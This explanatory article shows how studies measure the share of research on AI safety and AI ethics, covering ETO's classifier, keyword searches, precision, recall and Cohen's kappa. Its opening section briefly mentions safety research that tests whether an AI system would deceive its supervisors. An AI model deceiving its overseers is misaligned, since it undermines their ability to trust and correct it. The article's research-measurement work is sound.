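# Counting research papers on AI safety and AI ethics

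## How papers on AI safety and AI ethics are counted

AI safety and AI ethics are two areas of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do and how to prevent it. AI safety researchers want AI systems, especially very capable ones, to do what people intend. They work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended) and interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model). They also test whether a system would deceive its supervisors or help someone build a weapon. AI ethics researchers study harm to people and groups, much of it from systems already in use. For example, face-analysis software makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, and one health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that safety researchers treat alignment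 as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. The two areas overlap in their work on opaque models and human oversight.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities both say that their problems get too little attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle between them over funding and public attention. Some critics on the ethics side argue that worry about future catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Paper counts give one measure of how much attention each field gets. *Introducing Research Almanac*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, gives the safety share of AI research as an example of what ETO's dashboard could answer. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the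 Effective Altruism Forum, presents a dataset built to help set research priorities by giving an overview of the field, after its creators found no existing dataset that did so.

Counts of AI ethics papers go back further. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes one by researchers at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, who searched the titles of conference papers for words related to ethics. The number of papers on the subject more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, but the average number of matching titles at the major conferences stayed low.

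### The four steps of an estimate

Every estimate of a subject's share of research output takes the same four steps. Researchers choose a corpus, which is the collection of papers they will count from. They define the subject, use some method to select the papers that fit the definition, and divide the number selected by the number of papers in the corpus.

Roytburg and Miller give the number of papers at each stage of their count. They started with 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They left out preprints, which are posted online without waiting for peer review, partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. They defined safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and ethics as the study of AI's social, moral and philosophical implications. Their 114 safety keywords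 and 102 ethics keywords matched 11,831 papers. A language model then judged whether each of these was mainly about one of the two subjects, which left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller were studying who writes with whom rather than how much research covers these subjects, but their totals put the combined share of safety and ethics at 6.3 percent of the corpus.

Other groups have chosen differently at every step. ETO starts from a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles and limits its count to English-language articles on AI. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, start from 69,290 papers at ten conferences. ETO's staff labelled a set of articles by hand and then built a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, to imitate their judgment. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract, based on written definitions.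 They preferred this to keywords because the same word can mean different things. "Alignment" may refer to human values or to lining up two images, and "bias" may be social or statistical. Using a language model still requires the second step, defining safety, and Silva and Oduro call their definitions the main design decision of the study.

### Why each study draws its own boundary

The papers don't carry a reliable label, which makes them harder to count. When ETO's staff set out to count AI safety papers, they found no authoritative journal of AI safety, no single safety category in the leading research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs in the field.

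The Alignment Journal, a specialist journal, started inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Counting only the papers it publishes would miss much of what other people call safety research. According to *The Alignment Journal: organization, personnel and scope*, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were removed. The editors expect to reject benchmark papers, tests of what models can do that add no theory, and, for now, most work on ethics, governance and security engineering.

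AI ethics has more dedicated venues than AI safety. It has a journal, *AI and Ethics*, and two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the full proceedings of both conferences as their ethics collection. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to safety, so they extended an earlier dataset by hand with papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. However, the two ethics conferences don't publish all ethics research. Silva and Oduro found most of their ethics papers at the general conferences on machine learning and language processing.

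Subject codes are of limited help in counting these papers. The preprint repository that AI researchers use most has a machine-learning category that covers robustness, explanation and fairness along with everything else in machine learning. Its "computers and society" category groups computer ethics with computing law and education. The University of British Columbia lists a research subclass called *Social impacts of artificial intelligence*, which is closer to ethics but broader, since any social impact would qualify, and it does not mention safety.

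Even a code with the right name would give only an estimate of which papers belong under it. OpenAlex, a large open index of scholarly work, sorts papers into 4,516 topics. According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, a machine-learning model predicts each paper's topic from its text. OpenAlex replaced that model in October 2026. On a test set of random works, the new model's main topic matched the choice of two AI judges 81.7 percent of the time, against 24.8 percent for the old one, though OpenAlex warns that the test favours the new model. The topics kept their names, but many papers moved between them, so a count by topic could have changed between September and October even if the research had not.

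Each group writes its own rules, so two groups can classify the same paper differently. ETO's definition of safety includes work on unwanted bias in AI systems. Silva and Oduro put a paper on social bias in language models under ethics, unless its authors study the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Both choices are defensible but open to dispute, and the outcome matters to people outside the counting projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), point out that the borders of a discipline affect which researchers the public treats as experts and invites into political debate. *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on the topic*, Semafor's news report on ETO's count, says that some people in the field had criticized the widening of "AI safety" to cover subjects such as bias, while others had praised it.

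### Measuring how well a method selects

Even with a fixed definition, the selection method will make errors. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 papers, of which 50 are on AI safety, and a method selects 60 papers, 40 of which are on AI safety.

| | Truly on safety | Not on safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Left out | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the true fraction of papers on the subject, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. In a real study, researchers don't know the base rate, because it is what they are trying to measure. They estimate the method's errors by reading and labelling a sample of papers themselves and comparing their labels with the method's.

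Precision is the fraction of selected papers that are on the subject, here 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the fraction of papers on the subject that the method selects, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Specificity is the fraction of papers off the subject that the method leaves out, here 930 out of 950, or 97.9 percent.

A third of the selected papers are off the subject, despite a specificity of almost 98 percent, because the base rate is low. Papers off the subject outnumber papers on it by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces 20 wrong selections alongside the 40 right ones.

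Precision and recall usually trade off against each other. OpenAlex once tagged papers with every concept that scored above a threshold, which gave high recall and low precision. It now gives each paper one main subfield, so a paper on the statistics of cancer trials counts in only one subfield even though it covers several. This raises precision but misses some relevant papers. Silva and Oduro tried to get both high precision and high recall with two passes. In the first, they told the model to keep doubtful papers, because a later pass could remove irrelevant papers but not recover discarded ones. That pass kept 8,374 papers on safety or ethics, and the second cut them to 6,408.

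The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 in the example. Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. A method that selected all 1,000 papers would be useless because it would exclude nothing, yet it would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 5 percent. The ordinary average of the two is 0.53, while the F1 score is 0.10.

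The reported share in the example is 6 percent (60 out of 1,000), while the true share is 5 percent. In general, the reported share equals the true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision, here 5 × 0.80 / 0.67. A method with equal precision and recall therefore gives the right share, however many individual papers it gets wrong, because it wrongly includes as many papers as it misses.

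Cohen's kappa answers a different question, namely how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Take the same table, but let the columns be one labeller's verdicts and the rows another's. The first marks 50 papers as safety, the second marks 60, and they coincide on 40. They also agree in rejecting 930, so they give the same verdict on 970 papers out of 1,000, or 0.97. Had each of them scattered the same number of marks at random, both would have said yes to 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 of the papers and no to 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893, which makes 0.896 by luck alone. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

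κ = (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.71

Silva and Oduro use the conventional scale, on which kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial agreement and values above 0.80 are almost perfect agreement. Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters a great deal for rare subjects. A labeller who marked no papers as safety would still agree with the first labeller on 95 percent of them, but kappa would be 0. Silva and Oduro also explain that kappa has a drawback when one label dominates, because it can then fall sharply even though the labellers seldom disagree.

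A figure reported as kappa may be plain agreement. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who labelled 120 papers, and give 111 examples beside it. Since 111 divided by 120 is 0.925, the figure appears to be plain agreement, and the true kappa was probably lower.

### Growth in papers and growth in share

A field can publish far more papers each year without increasing its share of the wider research area. If safety papers rise from 50 to 150 a year while all AI papers rise from 1,000 to 3,000, the safety count triples but its share stays at 5 percent. If the total only doubled, to 2,000, the share would rise to 7.5 percent. A share's growth factor is the count's growth factor divided by the total's.

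ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that AI safety research grew 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, to about four times its earlier size, but remained at about 2 percent of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research more than doubled from 2017 to 2022 and that safety research grew much faster, so safety's share probably rose somewhat. Rounding to a whole percentage can hide a fair amount of change.

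At the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's corpus, the share of papers on AI safety rose roughly 13-fold between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 to 1,282, while the total number of papers a year nearly tripled, from 6,946 to 20,160. Silva and Oduro report shares so that readers don't mistake the growth of the conferences for the growth of the field.

The best-known estimates of the share of AI research that is about safety differ by a factor of about four. ETO puts the share at about 2 percent, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives 8.3 percent for two large conferences in 2026.

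## The Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate of about 2 percent

ETO's 2 percent is the share of AI articles in a single database that are about safety. ETO uses one machine-learning model to count the AI articles and another to count the safety articles, so an error in either model changes the share. Gaps in the database also change it if they leave out safety articles at a different rate from other AI articles.

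ETO is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre whose staff built the database and both models. Semafor reports that CSET received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a major advocate of AI safety.

### The Merged Academic Corpus

The database, called the Merged Academic Corpus, holds over 280 million articles from all fields of scholarship, including peer-reviewed publications, working papers and preprints, according to ETO's *Documentation*. ETO draws them from one commercial source, The Lens, and four open ones: the preprint repository arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Licence terms prevent ETO from releasing the raw corpus, so outsiders can't rerun the whole count. They can check part of it because CSET publishes its topic labels for articles that are also in OpenAlex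 (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, 2024).

The same work often appears in several of these sources, or twice in one, for example as a preprint and later as a conference paper. ETO merges two records if they share at least two of four things: the title, the abstract, the reference list and the DOI (a permanent identifier for an article). One of the four is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. ETO also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical. It ignores titles, abstracts and DOIs that occur more than ten times, since these tend to be generic and cause false matches. It gives the merged article the earliest year listed in any source. Because ETO merges duplicates, it can keep the preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out, which matters for a young field with no large conference of its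 own.

Both of ETO's models use titles and abstracts, but 51 percent of the records in the corpus have no abstract in any language, and only 41 percent have one in English. When a record has no abstract, a model has only the title and can easily miss a safety paper whose title is uninformative. But the 51 percent covers all of scholarship, including old and obscure work. Recent AI papers probably have abstracts far more often, so missing abstracts are likely a smaller problem for them.

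ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so the 2 percent describes research available in English. This affects China most. Many Chinese articles appear only in Chinese journals that none of the five sources covers, and ETO has lost access to Chinese databases it used to include. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) used an older version of the corpus that still contained one of these databases. In that study, 35 to 44 percent of AI papers had an author at a Chinese institution, depending on how the papers were selected. In ETO's English-language count for 2017 to 2022, the figure was 25 percent. The two counts differ in other ways, but the missing Chinese journals probably explain a good part of the gap. Nobody knows what share of the missing articles is about safety. If it is as low as in the Chinese research that ETO does cover, adding them would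 lower the worldwide share.

ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may also have material gaps, because the sources take time to add new publications. Since ETO measures growth by comparing the last year of a period with the first, articles missing from the last year make growth look slower. The effect on the share is harder to predict. If preprints enter the corpus sooner than journal articles, a subject that relies on preprints will have a share that looks somewhat too large in the newest year. Data for every year omit research that companies and armed forces never publish.

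### The filter that supplies the total

ETO had to identify AI articles among 280 million records, and it based its definition of AI on the subject tags that researchers choose for their arXiv preprints and volunteer editors correct. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) counted a preprint as AI research if it had at least one of seven tags, which cover artificial intelligence, machine learning (two tags), language, computer vision, robotics and multi-agent systems. They then trained SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers that uses the citations between them, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it would have one of these tags. The training set had 1,093,647 papers, of which 173,292 were on AI.

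On preprints that were not in its training data, the model had a precision of 89 percent and a recall of 87 percent. Its false positives nearly offset its false negatives, so it would undercount AI papers in this kind of material by only about 2 percent.

The model did worse on papers from 13 top AI conferences. Toney-Wails and colleagues found that it classified only 73 percent of them as AI, though ideally the share would be close to 100 percent. The share was 93 percent at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, 70 percent at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and 21 percent at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. On a larger set of 88,305 conference papers, Schoeberl and colleagues found a share of 81 percent. Some of the rejections were reasonable, such as that of a paper from a web conference that measured trade on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.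 Other rejected papers dealt with the mathematics of optimisation and came from the core machine-learning conferences. ETO now also trains separate models for vision, language and robotics, and it adds the AI tag to any article that one of them selects, which should recover some of the missed papers.

ETO can count an article as safety research only if it passes the AI filter. The rejected papers that Schoeberl and colleagues list include one on releasing data without exposing individuals and one on correcting selection bias. Both are close to subjects that safety and ethics researchers work on, though neither is clearly a safety paper. If the filter rejects such work unusually often, the estimated safety share will be too low.

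The total number of AI papers also depends on the method used to find them. Schoeberl and colleagues tried four methods on 72.6 million publications: keywords, a general subject classification, the arXiv-trained model, and clusters of papers that cite one another. The citation clusters gave 1.7 million AI papers, while the other three methods each found between 2.5 and 2.7 million. Together, the methods selected about five million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000. For the same number of safety articles, the safety share would be more than one and a half times as large if the total came from the citation clusters rather than the arXiv-trained model.

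ETO's total includes a large amount of applied work. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the ETO post that introduced the 2019–2024 data, reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research.

The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, is among the ten companies with the most AI articles in ETO's tables. A team that trains a standard model to read chest scans or forecast power demand adds an article to the AI total but usually not to the safety count. Machine-learning conferences accept fewer such papers, which is one reason to expect safety papers to make up a larger share there.

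### What ETO counts as AI safety research

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with "minimal adverse side effects", once people use them in the real world. The definition is based on the difference between laboratory conditions and actual use, where a system may encounter data unlike its training data, different demands, or inputs from someone who wants it to fail.

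ETO's staff also wrote rules of thumb for particular topics:

| Usually counts as AI safety | Usually does not count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noise and unfamiliar data | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explainability | Papers that rest their value on benchmark scores |
| Specifying goals, and alignment with human values and intentions | Arguments about which values are right |
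| Unwanted bias in AI systems or their data | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Building a specific idea of fairness or ethics into a system | Theory about what fairness or ethics means |
| Monitoring, control, and testing in the setting of use | AI tools for safety problems elsewhere, such as crime prevention |
| Governance measures and training that affect how a system performs | Most public policy research |
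| AI that works effectively with people | Research agendas, and studies of AI research itself |

Safety must be the main subject of the article, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else is not enough. The link to safety must also be direct. A paper arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than its rivals probably wouldn't count, but a paper on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values probably would. Side effects have to come directly from a system's actions, which rules out a paper on how widespread AI might one day destabilise governments. If a system's makers haven't stated their intentions, ETO's staff assume reasonable ones, for example that a carmaker doesn't want its self-driving cars to kill people. ETO excludes articles whose relevance is unclear.

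ETO calls this definition broad by design, and it does cover a wide range of topics. A method for explaining a hospital's diagnostic model counts even if its authors have never thought about advanced AI. The definition is much stricter about the kind of contribution. It excludes research agendas, such as a paper that sets out the unsolved problems of alignment, and most work on how governments could push companies towards safer AI, although many people in the field would call both safety research. The rules on governance are also hard to apply, because governance measures that affect a system's performance count, policy research mostly doesn't, and many papers include some of each.

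### How the classifier learned the definition

ETO's staff first gathered AI articles from the corpus, along with recent articles from conferences, workshops and repositories connected to safety. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not.

Other CSET researchers then independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written definition. The two sets of labels matched on 75 percent of the articles, so the researchers often disagreed about what the definition covered. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.4 if both readers marked 30 percent of the articles as safety, and 0.5 if both marked half. Either value falls short of substantial agreement.

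To make better use of a fairly small set of labels, ETO used weak supervision, which trains a classifier on labels produced by many imperfect rules. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a response to the cost of labelling by hand, one of the major obstacles to using machine learning. ETO used a commercial platform, Snorkel Flow. The approach comes from *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which presents a system that lets experts write rules of thumb, called labelling functions, instead of labelling examples one by one. The rules can be wrong and can overlap, and the software reconciles their outputs without access to the true labels. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster this way than by hand labelling.

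ETO's version had five steps:

1. The staff added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones. They used 15 percent of the combined set for developing rules, 15 percent for testing the finished model and 70 percent for training it.
2. They wrote 83 rules. Of these, 69 looked for words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue and year. The other 14 used clusters of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74 percent on the development set.
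3. They applied the rules to the articles. At least one rule gave a label to 99 percent of the development set, and an article got 5.3 labels on average. The rules conflicted on 10.5 percent of the articles.
4. The software combined the outputs into one "weak" label per article. Suppose two rules point to safety because an abstract mentions adversarial attacks and bias, while a third points the other way because of the venue. The software weighs the three and settles on a single label.
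5. ETO trained a logistic regression on the weak labels. A logistic regression gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and turns the sum into a probability.

ETO then ran the model on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent for safety articles, which gives an F1 score of 76.3 percent. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5 percent, which is the plain average of the scores for safety articles and for all other articles. This average is higher because articles that are not about safety are easier to recognise, with an implied F1 of about 88.7 percent. The 76.3 percent score is more relevant to estimating how much safety research there is.

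These scores are consistent with each other only if about 31 percent of the labelled articles in the validation set were on safety. Out of 1,000 such articles, 309 would be on safety, and the classifier would find 247 of them and wrongly select 91 others. Safety articles are many times rarer among AI articles in general, so the classifier may be less precise there. But ETO's staff had picked many of the test articles because they looked relevant, and an ordinary paper on chest scans should be easier to reject than one that is almost about safety. ETO acknowledges that the model sometimes produces false positives.

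By the same arithmetic, the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85 percent of the validation articles, whereas human readers agreed with each other on 75 percent. The two figures come from different sets of articles, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a better classifier alone would not remove the uncertainty in the estimate, because much of it comes from the definition.

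Some of the rules use the publication year, and any that treat newer articles as more likely to be about safety would add a little growth to the measured trend. The rules may also miss some newer work if their vocabulary is out of date. ETO launched the classifier in May 2023, and its log of major changes lists no new version since. Schoeberl and colleagues warn that the terms most closely tied to AI research changed a good deal between 2012 and 2022, and safety research on language models has changed quickly too.

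### Results for three periods

ETO has published results for three overlapping six-year periods. The table's figures for 2017–2022 come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, those for 2018–2023 from the follow-up post cited in the previous section, and those for 2019–2024 from the country tables in ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
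|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (derived) |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% | US 66%, China 365% |
| All AI articles | about 1.2 million | – | about 1.85 million (derived) |
| Safety share of AI articles | 2% | about 2% | about 3% (derived) |
| Citations per safety article | 33 | 28 | US 48, China 36 |
| Citations per AI article | 16 | 16 | US 34, China 22 |
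| Safety articles with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Safety articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Safety articles with European authors | 19% | 18% | – |

The totals here are derived from ETO's country figures. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with authors at American organisations, or 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. China's 6,772 articles, at 12 percent, imply the same total. For AI as a whole, ETO counts 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25 percent, and 261,681 with American authors, or 14 percent. Both imply a total of about 1.85 million. Allowing for rounding in the percentages, safety's share was between 2.9 and 3.2 percent. As a rougher check, if the nearly 200,000 articles on medicine are roughly 10 percent of AI research, the total is about 2 million and safety's share is 2.8 percent.

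The move from 2 to 3 percent is partly due to rounding. ETO's totals for 2017–2022, about 30,000 safety articles and about 1.2 million AI articles, give 2.5 percent. ETO didn't publish an AI total alongside the 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023. A share below 2.5 percent would require more than 1.8 million AI articles, nearly as many as in the later and busier period from 2019 to 2024, so the share may well have been above 2.5 percent in 2018–2023 too.

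Safety's share also rose within each period, which the six-year averages don't show. From 2017 to 2022, AI research grew by 121 percent and safety research by 315 percent, so safety's share in 2022 was almost 1.9 times its share in 2017. If both grew at a steady rate, the share went from about 1.7 percent to about 3.2 percent. "About 2 percent" fits the late 2010s but is probably too low for any year since 2022.

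Safety articles received an average of 33 citations in 2017–2022, against 16 for AI articles in general, and 28 against 16 in 2018–2023. In the latest data, safety articles have the higher average in each of the large producing countries, though the difference is sometimes small, as in Britain (37.8 against 34.2). A minority of articles receives most of these citations. ETO treats the 10 percent of articles with the most citations in each year as top-cited. American authors contributed to 1,643 top-cited safety articles in 2019–2024, about 14 percent of the American total, and those articles received about two thirds of all citations to American safety articles. A typical safety article therefore receives fewer citations than the average suggests.

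The list of companies suggests what kind of work the broad definition includes. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon are near the top for 2019–2024, and Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts and appliances, is in the top ten with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Companies that publish their findings on their own websites instead of in papers add little to this kind of count.

### Why the American share fell

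American organisations had authors on 40 percent of safety articles in 2017–2022, 30 percent in 2018–2023 and 21 percent in 2019–2024, but these figures may not be directly comparable because ETO changed its data between updates. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that in 2025 the staff replaced most of the affiliation data from outside sources with data from their own matching system. The new system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and some publication counts fell as a result. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost roughly 7 percent of its publications. It found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields.

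ETO hasn't published safety figures for the same period under both systems, so the effect of the change has to be inferred. Part of the fall is certainly real, because in the 2019–2024 data, which use one system throughout, American safety output grew by 66 percent while China's grew by 365 percent, Germany's by 139 percent and India's by 1,481 percent from a very small base.

The American count fell from about 13,500 articles for 2018–2023 (30 percent of 45,000) to 11,829 for 2019–2024, and growth elsewhere can't explain that. The count should have risen, because the later period replaces 2018 with 2024, a year with much higher American output. Losing 7 percent of publications would remove about 950 articles. The new affiliation data probably explains the rest of the drop and the absence of the expected increase. If so, the new system accounts for a few of the nine points between 30 and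 21 percent.

The earlier fall in the American share from 40 to 30 percent needs a different explanation, because the 2018–2023 figures probably predate the new system. China's share stayed the same and Europe's fell by only one point, so either the rest of the world's share rose sharply in a single update or, more likely, more articles had no recorded country. ETO's percentages are shares of all safety articles, including those without affiliation data, so missing data lowers every country's share. The problem also seems to be worse for safety than for AI in general. In the 2019–2024 data, the shares of the ten leading countries add up to 57 percent for safety and 69 percent for AI. Preprints may be part of the reason, since Schoeberl and colleagues could not identify a country for 35 percent of arXiv papers, compared with 13 percent of papers at top AI conferences.

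It is more reliable to compare how much of each country's own AI research is about safety, because an article with a missing affiliation is left out of both the safety count and the total. In 2019–2024 the share was 4.5 percent in the United States, 3.9 percent in Germany, 3.4 percent in Canada, 3.2 percent in Britain, 1.5 percent in China and 1.2 percent in India. For 2017–2021, Semafor reported 5 percent for the United States and 1 percent for China. The American share stayed roughly the same, and in the later period it was about three times the share in the Chinese research that ETO can see.

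## Selecting papers by keywords and citation links

A keyword search is the simplest alternative to a trained classifier such as ETO's. Researchers search a database for a list of words and count the matching records. This takes little effort, and anyone with access to the database can repeat it. The list is the weak point, because terms often vary among authors working on the same problem and overlap between different problems.

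### How a search string becomes a count

A search string joins words with AND and OR. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "align*" matches "aligned", "aligning" and "alignment". The researchers also choose which parts of each record to search, such as the title alone, or the title, abstract and author keywords. The database returns the matching records, and the researchers remove duplicates and count the rest.

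Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, used this string to find papers on fairness:

("AI" OR "algorithmic") AND ("bias" OR "fairness" OR "discrimination") AND "ethics"

A record must contain at least one term from each of the three groups. A paper called "The ethics of algorithmic discrimination in hiring" (an invented title) would match on its title alone. "Gender Shades: Intersectional accuracy disparities in commercial gender classification", a well-known 2018 paper on the errors of face-analysis software, has none of the six terms in its title, so it would match only if terms from all three groups appeared elsewhere in its record.

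Keywords with several meanings bring in the wrong papers. A search for "alignment" would return "Robust alignment of brain scans with machine learning", and a search for "AI" and "bias" would return "Correcting bias in rainfall forecasts with AI" (both titles are invented). *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a CSET brief by Toner and Acharya (2022), ran into this problem. Its keywords included "error correction", "transparency" and "human feedback", and the list led to groups of papers on spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records.

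A search string misses relevant papers that use none of its words. Searching titles for Toner and Acharya's 25 keywords would miss "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014), one of the first papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. It would also miss "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2014), by far the most cited interpretability paper they found. Pioneering papers are especially easy to miss because they appear before the field has settled on a name for the problem.

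Adding words to the list raises recall but usually lowers precision. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", the standard term for a system receiving data unlike its training data, because researchers use it in many parts of machine learning. Juric and colleagues dropped verifiability because they couldn't write a search string that returned mostly relevant papers. Keyword counts therefore favour topics with a distinctive vocabulary, regardless of their importance to the field.

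### A keyword count from 2020

Existing surveys of AI safety described the research without measuring it, so Juric and colleagues at the University of Zagreb set out to add numbers. They divided the field into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and wrote 13 search strings for its topics. They adjusted the strings in Scopus, a large index of journals and conference proceedings, until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were relevant, a measure they call "purity" but which is the same as precision. Then they ran the same strings in Web of Science, a similar index, and in Google Scholar. They did not estimate recall, so it is unknown how many relevant papers the strings missed.

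Juric and colleagues ran their searches in January 2020, covering papers from 1985 to 2019. They found that safety research had grown strongly from 2015 onwards, with interpretability contributing the most. AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, while AI policy had hardly existed before 2018. They give no overall total, but "machine learning" occurs 3,052 times among the papers' keywords, which suggests a collection of at least 3,000 documents, apart from any duplicates.

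Some of these results probably owe a good deal to the wording of the strings:

| Topic | Search string | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Any of four phrases ("AI ethics", "machine ethics", "friendly AI", "good AI"), or "risk" together with "superintelligence", or "AI" together with "existential risk" | Counts papers on superintelligence as ethics |
| AI policy | "AI policy" OR "AI governance" | Misses legal papers that speak of regulating algorithms |
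| Interpretability | ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence" | Includes many applied papers that mention interpretability |
| Value alignment | ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics" | Misses technical papers that don't mention ethics |

The interpretability string is very loose. Juric and colleagues searched all fields of each record for every string except the privacy one. In Scopus, those fields include the reference list, so a paper could match because of the title of a work it cited. Other common keywords in the collection include "forecasting" (1,289 times), "decision trees" (1,017) and "fuzzy systems" (929). The journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237) and *Neurocomputing* (200), which all publish a wide range of applied work. Many of these papers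 were probably about prediction models that happened to be easy to interpret. If so, a purity of 90 percent is plausible only if the Zagreb team judged relevance generously.

The search strings for AI ethics were much narrower. The leading ethics journals were *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, with 32 papers each. The top five ethics journals had 111 papers in total, compared with 1,039 for the top five technical journals. These totals can't be used to compare how much researchers published on the two subjects, because the technical search used common words like "interpretable" and the ethics search used set phrases such as "machine ethics". Ethics papers also appear more often in books and law reviews, which a ranking of journals covers poorly.

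The ethics string also puts papers on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) under AI ethics, while Juric and colleagues treat fairness as a topic within technical safety. Most people in either field today would do the reverse. Their fairness string also requires the word "ethics", so it can miss a purely mathematical paper on fair classification. This may be why they saw only slight growth in fairness research, even though a conference devoted to it, now called FAccT, had started in 2018.

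The AI policy result has a similar weakness. A lawyer writing about liability for self-driving cars in 2012 would have had little reason to use the phrase "AI governance". The sudden rise after 2018 shows that researchers had begun to use the phrase, but it is hard to tell from the count how much the research itself had grown.

The part of a paper's record that is searched matters as much as the choice of words. The researchers at Rio Grande do Sul, whose count appears in the AI Index, searched for ethics words in titles only. A title search has fewer false matches, since authors seldom put "ethics" in the title of a paper on something else, but it misses any paper that mentions the subject only in its abstract. With the same list of words, a search of whole records can find many times as many papers as a search of titles.

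### A wide search followed by human reading

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used keywords only as a first step and then read the papers. They searched the titles, abstracts and author keywords in Scopus and Web of Science on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term from each of three groups:

1. a name for the technology, such as "AI", "frontier AI", "machine learning" or "reinforcement learning"
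2. "safe*", "robust*" or "align*"
3. a word connected with some stage in the life of a system, such as "design", "model*", "data*", "train*", "operat*" or "delet*".

The third group excludes very few papers because almost every machine learning abstract contains "model" or "data", so the selection depends on the three word stems in the second group. The brain-scan title above would pass, as would any paper that describes its results as robust.

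The search produced 2,666 papers after duplicates were removed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, a method known as snowball sampling, which let them include some important preprints. They screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 383, about 14 percent of the total. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too closely tied to one application to be more widely useful.

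The figure of 2,666 is surprisingly low. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022 alone, and far more than one in 500 of them must mention robustness or safety in the abstract. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh probably applied a further restriction that they left out of their description of the search. Another team that ran the published search string would probably get a much larger number.

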